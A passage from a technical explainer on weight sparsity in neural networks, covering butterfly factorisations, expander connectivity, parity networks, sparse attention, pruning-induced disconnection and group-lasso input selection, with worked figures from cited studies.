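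$$H_4 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The right-hand matrix acts first and computes $u_1 = x_1 + x_2$, $u_2 = x_1 - x_2$, $u_3 = x_3 + x_4$ and $u_4 = x_3 - x_4$. The left-hand matrix combines values from the two halves, so the first output is $u_1 + u_3 = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4$ and the last is $u_2 - u_4 = x_1 - x_2 - x_3 + x_4$. Each row of each matrix has only two nonzero entries.

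Larger sizes follow the same recipe. Dao, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Fast Algorithms for Linear Transforms Using Butterfly Factorizations*, write the step from size $n/2$ to size $n$ as

$$H_n = \begin{pmatrix} I & I \\ I & -I \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} H_{n/2} & 0 \\ 0 & H_{n/2} \end{pmatrix},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix of size $n/2$. Repeating the step until only $H_1 = 1$ remains gives $\log_2 n$ factors, called butterfly factors after the crossing pattern of their connections.

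For $n = 1024$, the ten factors have two nonzero entries per row, for a total of $10 \times 1024 \times 2 = 20{,}480$ nonzero weights, compared with $1024^2 = 1{,}048{,}576$ in the single matrix. Each factor is 99.8% sparse, yet every output uses all 1,024 inputs. The number of inputs per output equals the $k^L$ limit, since $2^{10} = 1024$.

The 1,024 paths leading back from an output end at 1,024 different inputs, so exactly one path joins each input to each output. With only one path per input, no contributions from different paths can cancel, so structural dependence guarantees functional dependence. Every derivative is $+1$ or $-1$, so no threshold on derivatives could single out a few inputs as important.

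Random wiring with the same fan-in would reach fewer inputs. With $n = 1024$, $p = 2/1024$ and ten steps, the recursion gives about 496 inputs, fewer than half of the total.

If we instead prune the single matrix to the same number of weights, 20,480, each output keeps 20 inputs on average and the transform is badly wrong, because all the entries have the same magnitude and none is negligible. Dao and colleagues compared the two methods on several standard transforms, using equal numbers of weights. Keeping the largest entries of the matrix could not reproduce the transforms, while training a product of butterfly factors recovered most of them to machine precision at sizes up to 1,024.

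The butterfly network is linear, so it computes the same function as one fully dense layer. The sparsity of a linear network therefore depends on how its designer factors it, and this function is 0% sparse as one matrix but 99.8% sparse as a product of ten. A ReLU network can also use every input with few weights, because any number $z$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, so a pair of ReLU units can carry each intermediate value. For $n = 1024$, the ReLU network has 73,728 nonzero weights among about 37.7 million, which is again 99.8% sparse, and it computes exactly the same transform.

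The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, has the same structure, but its weights are complex numbers and its inputs are reordered. Its sparse form is the fast Fourier transform. Dao and colleagues point out that this is an instance of a general result. The smallest number of nonzero weights in any factorisation of a matrix equals, up to a constant factor, the fewest additions and multiplications by constants needed to apply the matrix. The number of weights in a deep linear network therefore measures the work of computing the outputs and has no fixed relation to how many inputs they use.

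Butterfly layers can also be trained as part of a classifier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a network with one fully connected hidden layer reached 46.0% accuracy. Replacing that layer with two butterfly products in a row raised accuracy to 48.7% with about 57 times fewer parameters. Part of this reduction comes from reusing the same numbers in several blocks of a factor, so the factor has more nonzero entries than parameters. A single butterfly product can still connect every unit in the layer to every pixel.

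### Networks designed to keep every input connected

Engineers who want sparse weights often still want every input to be able to affect the output, because a unit cannot learn from an input it cannot use. Prabhu and colleagues build their image classifiers from expander graphs, which have few connections but no isolated regions. In an expander, any set of up to half the nodes has at least $1 + \gamma$ times as many neighbours as members, for a fixed $\gamma > 0$.

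Their sensitivity theorem concerns a network with $n$ nodes in every layer, where each node has exactly $D$ connections to the next layer and $D$ to the previous one. Every input has a path to every output once the depth is of order $\log n$. The proof follows the connections forwards from any input $u$. The set of nodes reached grows by a factor of at least $1 + \gamma$ per layer until it includes half of a layer, which takes a number of layers proportional to $\log n$. The set reached by going backwards from any output $v$ grows in the same way. In a middle layer, both sets include at least half the nodes, and one extra layer ensures that one of them includes more than half, so they must overlap. A node in the overlap lies on a path from $u$ to $v$.

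The $k^L$ limit shows that this depth is close to the minimum. A network with fan-in $D$ needs at least $\log n / \log D$ layers to use all $n$ inputs, so 1,000 inputs and a fan-in of 5 require at least five layers.

Requiring every input to have $D$ outgoing connections ensures that none is left out. Prabhu and colleagues instead let each output pick $D$ inputs at random, so the number of outgoing connections varies from input to input. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and $D = 5$, about seven inputs on average would have no outgoing weights, and the network could not use them. This average falls quickly as $D$ increases and is well below one at $D = 20$.

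Prabhu and colleagues tested whether reach improves accuracy when the number of weights is fixed. They compared expander connections with grouped convolution, a common way to save weights that divides a layer's channels (the sets of features it computes across the image) into groups and connects each output channel only to its own group. They applied both methods at equal sparsity to the later layers of MobileNet, a small image classifier, and trained each version twice on ImageNet. Expander connections were more accurate at every level of sparsity they tried. With half the connections in those layers kept, accuracy was 58.2% for expander connections and 57.5% for groups. With one sixteenth kept, it was 44.6% and 39.0%. The original network scored 63.4%.

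The evidence is limited to two runs per setting on one architecture, but the gap widened from less than one percentage point to more than five, while repeated runs differed by about half a point or less. In these runs, using more of the available channels raised accuracy by several points without adding weights. A designer who optimises accuracy for a fixed number of weights would therefore tend to move away from feature sparsity.

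### Functions built from small parts

Low fan-in is possible for almost any function anyone would want to compute. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function of $d$ variables compositionally sparse if it is a composition of simpler functions whose number grows at most polynomially in $d$, each depending on at most a small constant number of variables. They prove that every efficiently computable function has this property.

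The proof uses Boolean circuits, networks of simple logical operations on bits. A computer program that runs for $T$ steps can be converted into a circuit with on the order of $T \log T$ gates. A tree of two-input gates can then replace each gate that has more inputs. For example, an AND of 12 bits becomes a tree of 11 two-input ANDs. The resulting circuit has fan-in 2 and still has polynomial size.

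The theorem covers functions that a deterministic program can compute in time polynomial in the length of the input, where the input is a finite string of bits. Real-valued functions need an additional assumption about precision. In *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, which names the language model GPT-5 on its author line, Poggio (2025) rounds their inputs and outputs to a fixed number of bits. If the running time is polynomial in the number of bits, a circuit with a fan-in of at most 3 computes the rounded function, and small groups of ReLU units can replace its gates. This guarantees accuracy at the rounded inputs, but accuracy between them also requires a limit on how fast the function can change.

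The theorem doesn't imply that training will find such a network. Danhofer and colleagues cite a classic result from cryptography that if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, no efficient method can learn every polynomial-size circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs. They also note that one function can have many decompositions, and leave open which of them a trained network would use.

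The theorem places little restriction on feature sparsity. A low-fan-in network can compute a function whether the function uses two of its 1,000 inputs or all 1,000. In both cases, a layer with 1,000 inputs and a fan-in of 3 is 99.7% sparse.

### Parity

Parity is a clear example of a function in the second group. The parity of $n$ bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Flipping any single bit flips the answer, whatever the other bits are, so parity depends on every input at every setting.

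Two bits $a$ and $b$ have parity $|a - b|$, which a network can compute as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$. A network can compute the parity of eight bits by taking the parity of each of four pairs, then of each of the two pairs of results, then of the last two results. Poggio uses the same tree to multiply eight numbers in pairs. If each number is $+1$ or $-1$, the product is $-1$ exactly when an odd number of them are $-1$, so on these inputs his tree computes parity.

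For 1,024 bits, the tree has ten levels and can be written as a ReLU network with 6,138 nonzero weights and no biases. Each unit in the second level or above subtracts one sum of two ReLUs from another, so no unit has more than four incoming weights. A fully connected network with the same layer sizes would have about 1.75 million weights, so the tree network is more than 99.6% sparse.

A dense network with one hidden layer can compute the same function. Parity depends only on how many bits are 1, so each of 1,024 hidden units can add up all the bits and subtract a different threshold, and the output can combine the units into a zigzag that alternates between 0 and 1. This takes 1,049,600 weights, about 171 times as many as the tree, and none of them is zero. The two networks agree on every string of bits and both use all 1,024 inputs. (The zigzag is also a counterexample to one of Poggio's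 claims. He writes that a network without the tree's depth would need exponentially many neurons for his product of eight numbers, but for inputs of $+1$ and $-1$, eight hidden units are enough.)

Parity is the earlier two-switch example with more inputs. If the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, knowing 1,023 of the 1,024 bits lets you predict the parity no better than chance.

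The tree is still easy to follow, because the outputs of each pair of ReLU units add up to the parity of a known block of bits. Sparse weights can make the steps of a computation easier to trace even when the output uses every input.

### Attention connects words without storing a weight for each link

So far, every connection between two units has been a stored weight that pruning could remove. Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, have connections of another kind. A transformer divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of activations for each token's position. Its attention heads move information between positions. In a model that generates text from left to right, the output of one head at position $i$ is

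$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

The value $v_j$ is a list of numbers computed from the activations at position $j$. The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well a query computed at position $i$ matches a key computed at position $j$. The model computes queries, keys and values using the same stored weight matrices at every position, but it recalculates the links $a_{ij}$ for each text.

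In a text of 1,000 tokens, one head has 500,500 of these links, and none counts as a weight. The softmax formula for $a_{ij}$ never gives exactly zero, so after a single attention layer the last position can depend on all 1,000 tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes attention patterns as usually diffuse, with every token attending to every other.

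Pruning an attention head's weight matrices doesn't remove its links between positions and can even spread them more evenly. If every query and key weight in the head is zero, all the scores are zero, softmax gives every available position the same share, and the last of 1,000 tokens takes 1/1000 of its input from each position. As long as some of the value weights remain, the head averages over the whole text. In one of their weight-sparse language models, Gao and colleagues found a circuit that uses such an average to count open brackets.

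For a transformer, $k^L$ limits only how many activations at a single position an output can depend on. A limit on the number of tokens must also include the attention links.

### Does sparse attention point to a few words?

One response is to make the attention links themselves sparse. Before large language models became common, researchers hoped that this would show which words a text classifier relied on. They usually replaced softmax with sparsemax, which can give exact zeros. For scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives shares of about 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, while sparsemax gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

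*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested this hope on three tasks. Two involved judging the sentiment of film reviews, each with a different dataset, and the third was classifying newsgroup posts by topic. In each model, an encoder read the whole text and produced a list of activations for each word's position, and attention then selected among these positions. Some encoders were transformers, and others were bidirectional LSTMs, an older design that passes information along the text in both directions.

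An encoder's activations at one word's position can also carry information about other words. In "the film was not good", the activations at "good" may already include the effect of "not". A classifier that attends only to that position would then use one internal feature vector, but its output would depend on at least two words. This is the same multi-layer problem, because a sparse last step follows an encoder that has already mixed the inputs.

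Meister and colleagues measured the mixing by calculating the gradient of each position's activations with respect to every word. They summarised how evenly the influence was spread with a normalised entropy, which is 0 when one word has all the influence and 1 when all words have equal influence. Averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93 across the models and tasks. On the longer film reviews, the transformer scored 0.76 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. In a 200-word text, a score of 0.72 is equivalent to about 45 words sharing the influence equally, so even if the model attended to a single position, its decision would still depend on more than a few words.

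The influence of the words on the final decision remained widely spread under sparse attention. On the film reviews, attention matched that influence less closely as attention became sparser. Attention agreed better with the influence of the internal positions, so it could help identify which positions mattered, even though it gave little guidance about the words.

Meister and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that sparser attention spread the influence of the words more widely, but it conflicts with the correlations they report. Those correlations, between their sparsity setting and the entropy, are negative, from $-0.41$ to $-0.94$, and higher values of the setting mean sparser attention. Read literally, they mean that influence became more concentrated as attention became sparser. Either a sign or the interpretation is wrong, so this result can't settle the question.

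The other findings don't depend on that sign, but they have limits too. Gradients measure local dependence and can miss the effect of replacing a word. Meister and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and mention that Treviso and Martins (2020) found sparse attention helpful under a different measure of explanation quality.

The more recent *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) makes attention sparse throughout a language model instead of only at the end. It adds a gate, either open or closed, to every attention link. The match between query and key determines the probability that the gate opens. Further training then reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction error close to a target.

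In GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and texts of 64 tokens, 0.22% of the links remained, and the prediction loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, with texts of 512 tokens, 0.44% remained, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. The method doesn't set any weights to zero, so these models have sparse attention but dense weights.

The circuits behind particular behaviours also shrank. Draye and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that accounted for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. On some tasks, the sparse models needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components, which makes it easier to trace how information moves through the model.

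These measurements don't show how many words the output uses. GPT-2 has 144 attention heads in 12 layers. With 0.22% of links open, an average head connects a position to about 0.07 of the roughly 32 positions available to it, but all the heads together give it about ten links. Information that reaches a position in one layer can move to another position in a later layer, so these links could still carry the influence of most of a 64-token text to its last position.

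## When ordinary pruning does cut inputs off

Pruning cuts an input off from an output exactly when it breaks every path of nonzero weights between them. If this happens for every output, the model no longer depends on that input at all. Most pruning rules score weights individually and don't take these paths into account, but they can still cut an input off by accident.

The simplest way for pruning to cut off an input is to remove all the weights leaving it. In a wide layer this rarely happens by chance. With 1,000 hidden units and 98% random sparsity, the probability for a given input is about two in a billion. Removal is much more likely if the input is always zero, such as a corner pixel that is black in every training image. The weights leaving such an input have zero gradient, so only weight decay changes them. Weight decay is a common penalty that shrinks all weights slightly at every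 training step, so these weights move towards zero and magnitude pruning removes them. Wanda also removes them early, because an input of size zero gives them a score of zero.

An input can also keep some of its weights but lose every path to the output further on. In *PHEW*, Patil and Dovrolis (2020) call a hidden unit a stub if it has lost all its connections on one side but not on the other. If every weight leaving an input leads to a stub, the input has no path to the output. When stubs accumulate in a layer, the layer can eventually lose all its weights, which is called layer collapse. Patil and Dovrolis avoid stubs by keeping whole input-to-output paths and pruning everything else. In VGG19, an image classifier, keeping random paths was only marginally better than pruning random weights at moderate sparsity. At extreme sparsity, pruning random weights failed suddenly, while accuracy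 declined gradually with the path method.

Finally, the network can split into separate blocks. Suppose every layer has 1,000 units in ten blocks of 100, with no weights between blocks. The network is 90% sparse, and no output can depend on more than 100 inputs, however many layers there are. Random pruning to 90% would leave practically every output connected to every input after two layers. The split lasts only if the blocks line up from layer to layer, and ordinary pruning does nothing to align them.

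Pruning sometimes detaches small fragments of a network. In *Sparsest Models Elude Pruning*, Zhang and Papyan (2024) pruned small networks that classify points on a two-dimensional spiral. One pruned network kept 59 nonzero parameters and reached 76.5% accuracy, but several of its units belonged to fragments with no complete path from input to output. The weights in those fragments counted toward the 59 but did not contribute to the classification. An exhaustive search over small architectures found a network with 30 nonzero parameters and 96% accuracy. Zhang and Papyan attribute the pruned network's shortcomings to the failure of pruning methods to align the weights of consecutive layers.

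### Direct and effective sparsity

The usual measure of sparsity is the fraction of weights that have been removed, so it doesn't count stranded weights, which are nonzero but lie on no path from an input to an output. *Connectivity Matters* (Vysogorets and Kempe, 2021) calls this measure direct sparsity and offers an alternative, effective sparsity, which counts stranded weights as removed too. In the paper's illustration, pruning removes 11 of a network's 21 weights and strands 5 of the other 10, so direct sparsity is 52% and effective sparsity is 76%.

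The gap can be far larger. Vysogorets and Kempe randomly removed 99% of the weights from LeNet-300-100, a fully connected classifier of handwritten digits with 784 input pixels, hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, and ten outputs. Effective sparsity was about 99.9%, so only about one in ten of the remaining weights was still on a path from an input to an output.

The layer sizes explain this result. Only about 10 of the last layer's 1,000 weights survive, so the outputs connect to at most about 10 of the 100 units in the second hidden layer. If we apply the estimate for random pruning backwards from there, about 29 weights in the middle layer and 215 in the first still connect to an output, which brings the total to roughly 250 of the 2,662 surviving weights. By the same estimate, the ten outputs together depend on about 190 of the 784 pixels, and a single output depends on about 23 on average.

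SynFlow, which prunes networks before training, showed no gap at the same sparsity. It scores each weight by the total strength of the paths through it, so a weight on no path scores zero, the lowest possible score. SynFlow prunes in 100 rounds and recalculates the scores each time, so it removes weights stranded in one round during the next. An iterative version of SNIP, which scores a weight by its size times the gradient of the training loss, has almost no gap for the same reason.

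Measuring effective instead of direct sparsity changes how pruning methods compare. On LeNet-300-100, SynFlow was clearly more accurate than SNIP and another method, GraSP, at equal direct sparsity, but less accurate than both at equal effective sparsity. The differences were smaller in purely convolutional classifiers, where a kernel of several weights connects each pair of channels and the connection breaks only if all of them are zero. In a language model at 50% sparsity, the gap between direct and effective sparsity should be negligible, because a unit with 4,096 incoming weights would almost never lose all of them by chance.

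Vysogorets and Kempe define a weight as inactive if the output never depends on its value, and say that this is equivalent to the weight lying on no path from input to output. The equivalence does not strictly hold in networks with biases, because a unit with no incoming weights still outputs the constant $\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$, so its outgoing weights can affect the final output. These weights carry no information about the input, and they can be removed without changing the output by adding their constant contribution to the next layer's biases.

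Effective sparsity reflects the number of weights in use more accurately than direct sparsity, but it doesn't measure how many inputs each output depends on. In the Walsh–Hadamard network, direct and effective sparsity are both 99.8%, yet every output depends on all 1,024 inputs.

### Circuits with no path from the image

Disconnection also limits how far researchers can shrink a circuit. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) isolate the part of an image classifier that computes one feature, the activations of a single convolutional filter. They score each kernel by multiplying its activations by the gradient of the target feature with respect to those activations. They then keep the highest-scoring kernels among those with a path to the target, and do not retrain the network.

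They tested many such circuits in a version of AlexNet trained to have more near-zero kernels. With 1% of the relevant kernels kept, 5.7% of the circuits had no path left from the image to the feature. That share rose to 29.8% with 0.5% kept and 80.7% with 0.1% kept. No circuits disconnected in the tests that kept more than 1%.

A disconnected circuit gives the same output for every image, so it depends on zero pixels. It would be the simplest circuit if measured by number of inputs, but Hamblin and colleagues reasonably gave it a score of zero for preserving the feature. Other features survived equally severe pruning. For one filter in AlexNet's third layer, 13 of 12,864 kernels were enough to produce activations that correlated highly with the originals.

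### Input-layer starvation

Pruning can do serious damage at the input even when the network stays connected. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) studied a small convolutional network that classifies internet traffic as benign or as one of 33 types of attack. Its first layer slides 64 three-weight filters along a list of 39 traffic features and has only 192 of the network's 29,120 prunable weights.

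Biswas trained five copies of the network, removed the smallest 80% of the weights in every layer, and trained the rest for another eight passes through the data. Average accuracy fell from 70.8% to 55.2%. Macro-F1, which averages the scores for all classes and so counts rare attacks as much as common ones, fell from 0.542 to 0.271.

Biswas tested whether the first layer was responsible by varying its sparsity while keeping the other layers at 80%. A class counts as damaged here if, in at least three of the five copies, the share of its records that the network labels correctly fell by at least ten percentage points and by more than the normal variation between copies.

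| First-layer sparsity | First-layer weights left | Filters still connected (of 64) | Macro-F1 | Classes damaged (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 192 | 64 | 0.529 | 2 |
| 20% | 154 | 64 | 0.527 | 1 |
| 50% | 96 | 58 | 0.487 | 4 |
| 80% | 38 | 35 | 0.271 | 17 |
| 90% | 19 | 19 | 0.074 | 25 |
| 95% | 10 | 10 | 0.016 | 25 |

Keeping 154 more weights in the first layer, out of nearly 6,000 in the pruned network, therefore prevented almost all of the damage. The distribution of the surviving weights also mattered. When 96 first-layer weights were spread over all 64 filters, macro-F1 fell by 0.018 from its value before pruning, compared with 0.212 when the same number were concentrated in 32 filters.

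Most of the failure came from batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's output using a running mean and variance estimated during training. After pruning and further training, the stored means for a few surviving filters were off by up to 0.77 standard deviations. Recalculating the statistics on unlabelled training data, without changing any weights, raised macro-F1 from 0.271 to 0.502. Biswas suggests that the running estimates become noisy when a few filters carry most of the signal for rare classes, but hasn't established this.

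Almost half of the filters had lost the input, but the outputs still depended on it. A convolutional weight slides along the whole list of traffic features, so even one surviving weight takes input from nearly every feature. The network therefore did not fail because it had stopped using some of them. The information needed to recognise the collapsed classes also survived, since simple classifiers trained on the pruned network's last hidden layer could still do well at recognising every such class that was tested.

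Biswas also pruned the input layer of a fully connected network heavily, leaving 38 weights for 39 features. Each weight connects one feature to one unit, so at least one feature must have lost all its connections. If the remaining weights were placed at random, about 14 features would have lost theirs. Macro-F1 fell by 0.323. Recalculating the normalisation statistics recovered only 44% of this loss, compared with 85% in the convolutional network, as would be expected if some useful information never entered the network.

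A further test fixed the number of input weights at 96 and varied their arrangement. Connecting a single feature to 96 units reduced macro-F1 by 0.51, to about 0.04. This network's decisions could be explained using one feature, but the network is nearly useless. Connecting 32 features to three units reduced macro-F1 by a similar amount, 0.54. The network needed several features and enough units to combine them in different ways.

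The networks were small, and the size of the effect depends on the data. On a second set of traffic records, the convolutional network lost a similar amount of macro-F1, but recalculating the statistics recovered only 38% of the loss. The experiments still show that a pruned network may use fewer inputs because pruning has broken it.

### How repeated pruning produces local receptive fields

Pruning can also improve a network by removing connections to inputs. A unit's receptive field is the set of model inputs with a path to it. Units in convolutional networks have small, local receptive fields by design. Pellegrini and Biroli (2021) found in *Sifting out the features by pruning* that repeated pruning can make the receptive fields in a fully connected network local too.

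They used 1.3 million photographs, reduced to 32×32 pixels, in 1,000 categories. With three colour values per pixel, the network had 3,072 model inputs, and it had three hidden layers of 1,024 units. Their method, iterative magnitude pruning, alternates training and pruning like that of Han and colleagues, but also resets the surviving weights between rounds. In each round, they trained the network for 100,000 steps, removed the 30% of remaining weights with the smallest magnitudes in each hidden layer, and reset the others to their values after 1,000 steps of the first training run.

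After $n$ rounds, $0.7^n$ of the weights remain, so 13 rounds leave about 1%. By then, accuracy had risen from below 9% to above 12%. Both accuracies are low for this task, but chance is 0.1%, and nothing built into the network specified which pixels were neighbours.

At 99% sparsity, a first-layer unit has 31 inputs on average. Random pruning would leave most units close to that number, whereas iterative pruning left some units with far more and many with fewer. Removing the units with the most inputs reduced accuracy much faster than removing the others.

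To measure whether a unit's inputs were close together, Pellegrini and Biroli counted pairs of inputs connected to the same unit. For a displacement $d$, such as two pixels to the right, the count is

$$S(d) = \sum_j \;\sum_{i,\,i' \text{ separated by } d} m_{ij}\,m_{i'j},$$

where $m_{ij}$ is 1 if the weight from input $i$ to unit $j$ survives and 0 otherwise. The counts were highest for small displacements, and the concentration grew as pruning continued. Random pruning gave no such pattern. Many of the best-connected units had inputs along short lines or in small patches, with positive weights beside negative ones, so they responded to edges and colour contrasts much like the filters of a convolutional network.

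The weights apparently have to encode something useful about the task before their magnitudes can indicate which pixels to keep. The images and the pruning rule alone were not enough to produce local fields. As Pellegrini and Biroli reduced the training set towards 2% of its original size, the surviving connections came to look random. They also sorted the 1,000 categories into ten groups, either meaningful ones, such as dogs or devices, or arbitrary ones. With meaningful groups, local fields appeared and accuracy passed 36%. With arbitrary groups, the connections looked random and accuracy reached only 13%.

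### Why the fields become local

Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, propose that the cause lies in the sharp edges of natural images. The difference between two neighbouring pixels is usually small but occasionally very large, where an edge runs between them. A weighted sum over many scattered pixels tends to have a more bell-shaped distribution. Redman and colleagues measure this with the kurtosis of $\lambda$, the weighted sum entering a unit before its ReLU:

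$$\mathrm{kurt}(\lambda) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\lambda - \bar\lambda)^4\big]}{\big(\mathbb{E}\big[(\lambda - \bar\lambda)^2\big]\big)^2}.$$

Here $\bar\lambda$ is the mean of $\lambda$ over the images. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for one with more extreme values. They hypothesize that each round of pruning raises the kurtosis, which makes the fields more local and so raises the kurtosis further in later rounds.

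Their most convincing test used artificial images with the same pixel means and covariances as the photographs but no higher-order structure, and therefore no sharp edges. Iterative pruning produced no local fields even though neighbouring pixels were still correlated, so correlation between neighbours isn't enough to produce them in this setting.

On the real images, iterative pruning produced narrower fields and higher kurtosis than removing the same share of weights all at once. Random pruning did not significantly raise the kurtosis.

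To study individual weights, they calculated how much the kurtosis would change if one weight were removed. For a unit with kurtosis above 3, this "cavity score" is

$$\frac{\mathrm{kurt}(\lambda^{(-j)}) - \mathrm{kurt}(\lambda)}{\mathrm{kurt}(\lambda)},$$

where $\lambda^{(-j)}$ leaves out the contribution of input $j$. A positive score means that removing the weight would make the distribution less normal. On average, weights had a positive score just before the round that removed them and a negative score before that. The weights removed in round 8, for example, had a clearly negative average until the seventh round was over.

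This timing fits the hypothesis, but it is only a correlation between averages. Redman and colleagues make the stronger claim that pruning raises kurtosis as much as possible, which the correlation doesn't establish, and they acknowledge that checking every possible choice of weights is infeasible. They also point to a theoretical study of a simpler network in which local fields required inputs with kurtosis below 3, whereas the weighted sums in their network had kurtosis above 3. Edges seem to be necessary here, but the exact mechanism is less certain.

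### Local units, global outputs

The final outputs can depend on many inputs even when first-layer units have small receptive fields. At 99% sparsity, the average first-layer unit in Pellegrini and Biroli's network receives 31 of the 3,072 inputs, and the average input feeds ten first-layer units. Units in the second and third hidden layers have about ten incoming weights each. A second-layer unit can therefore depend on about 300 inputs, and a third-layer unit on all 3,072 if the receptive fields overlap little.

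In practice, the fields do overlap. Pellegrini and Biroli found that second-layer fields were still fairly local at 99.7% sparsity. But they pruned only the three hidden layers, so every output stayed connected to every unit in the last hidden layer, and pruning could not disconnect a pixel from one output without disconnecting it from all 1,000.

If the surviving first-layer weights were placed at random, we would expect fewer than one of the 3,072 inputs to lose all its connections. The real weights are concentrated at the centre and borders of the image, so the true number could be higher. Still, each output very probably has a path from most of the image. The local fields make individual first-layer units easier to describe, because a person can look at a small patch and see an edge detector, but the "dog" output still depends on more than a few pixels.

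### Pruning within rows, within layers and across the network

The group of weights that a pruning rule compares with each other also affects which inputs survive. In LeNet-300-100 at 99% sparsity, random pruning within each layer removes all 100 of an output's incoming weights about 37% of the time, so that output no longer depends on any pixels.

Pruning within rows, as Wanda does, prevents this by keeping fan-in equal within each layer. Each output would keep one weight, each unit in the second hidden layer three, and each unit in the first hidden layer seven or eight. But the rule doesn't protect outgoing weights. Ten outputs with one weight each still connect to at most ten of the 100 units in the layer before them, so at least 90 of those units still don't affect any output. If the surviving weights are placed at random within each row, the outputs together still depend on only about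 190 pixels.

Pruning every layer by the same percentage harms small layers most. Vysogorets and Kempe propose keeping a share $1/(Fn_\ell + 1)$ of a layer with $n_\ell$ weights, where $F$ is chosen to give the desired total. For LeNet-300-100 at 99% sparsity, this would keep about 520 of the 1,000 weights in the last layer and 1,090 of the 235,200 in the first. Uniform pruning keeps more than twice as many in the first layer, but with random pruning inside each layer, their allocation would connect the outputs to about 580 pixels instead of 190, because few hidden units would be cut off from the outputs. In the traffic classifier, where the first layer is the smallest, the same formula would keep about 183 of the 192 first-layer weights instead of 38.

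Magnitude pruning across the whole network applies one threshold to all layers, so layers with larger weights keep more of them. In the traffic classifier, this kept 71% of the first layer's weights at 80% total sparsity, and macro-F1 was 0.527. Biswas presents this as an observation about these networks, not as a general rule. One likely reason the first layer kept so many weights is that common initialisation schemes give larger starting weights to units with fewer inputs, and each first-layer filter has only three inputs. A first layer with thousands of inputs would tend to start with smaller weights and might lose more of them.

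A global threshold can also remove a whole layer, which disconnects every output from every input unless other connections bypass that layer. Vysogorets and Kempe found global magnitude pruning completely unreliable on VGG-19 when they retrained the pruned networks.

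## Methods that limit the number of inputs directly

Some methods remove model inputs, such as pixels or protein levels, directly. They treat all the weights leaving an input as one group, and either keep or remove the whole group. Pruning rules that score weights individually remove an input only if they happen to prune all of its weights.

### Why penalising single weights does not select inputs

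Adding $\lambda \sum |W_{ij}|$ to the training loss applies the Lasso's L1 penalty to a network. The penalty pulls each weight towards zero with the same force, regardless of the other weights, so an input loses all its outgoing weights only by chance.

If two inputs feed two hidden units, the first input could have weights $(1, 1)$ and the second $(0, 0)$, or they could have weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Half the weights are zero and the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$ in both cases, but the network uses only one input in the first case and both in the second.

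The group lasso instead penalises the length of each input's list of weights:

$$\lambda \sqrt{K} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert w_j \rVert_2, \qquad \lVert w_j \rVert_2 = \sqrt{W_{1j}^2 + \dots + W_{Kj}^2}.$$

Here $w_j$ is column $j$ of the first weight matrix and $K$ is the number of units in the first hidden layer. Many papers leave out $\sqrt{K}$, since it is the same for every input. In the example, the lengths add up to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for the first network and 2 for the second. If both fit the data equally well, training now favours the first network, which uses one input.

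The two penalties also set different conditions for removing an input. Proximal gradient descent, a common way to train with such penalties, takes an ordinary gradient step and then shrinks the weights, setting small ones to exactly zero. With L1, a weight becomes zero if its magnitude is below some threshold $\tau$, so an input survives as long as its largest weight exceeds $\tau$. With the group lasso, the shrinking step is

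$$w_j \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\tau\sqrt{K}}{\lVert w_j \rVert_2}\right) w_j,$$

which removes the input once the root-mean-square of its $K$ weights falls to $\tau$. In a layer of 400 units, one weight just above the threshold is enough to save an input from L1, but not from the group lasso.

Scardapane and colleagues compared penalties on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Their L1 penalty set 91% of the first-layer weights to zero, yet the network still used 658 pixels on average. With weight decay, which isn't meant to produce zeros, the network used 676 pixels after they rounded tiny weights to zero, only 18 more than with L1. The sparse group lasso, which combines the group lasso with L1, removed 96% of the first-layer weights and left 582 pixels, with the same 97% accuracy as L1. This gain over L1 is modest. They applied the penalty to every layer because they also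 wanted to remove hidden units.

Feng and Simon (2019), in *Sparse-Input Neural Networks for High-dimensional Nonparametric Regression and Classification*, apply the sparse group lasso to the first layer only and put a squared penalty on the later layers. Without the squared penalty, training could shrink the lasso penalty toward zero without dropping any inputs. In a ReLU network, for example, halving the first-layer weights and biases and doubling the second-layer weights halves the lasso penalty but leaves the output unchanged.

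Feng and Simon also prove that if the best network uses $s$ of $p$ inputs, their method's prediction error exceeds that network's by at most an amount of order $s^{5/2}\log(p)/n$ for $n$ examples. Going from a thousand inputs to a million only doubles $\log p$. The proof assumes that training finds the lowest possible value of the penalised loss, which they acknowledge their algorithm doesn't guarantee.

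### The group lasso keeps too many inputs

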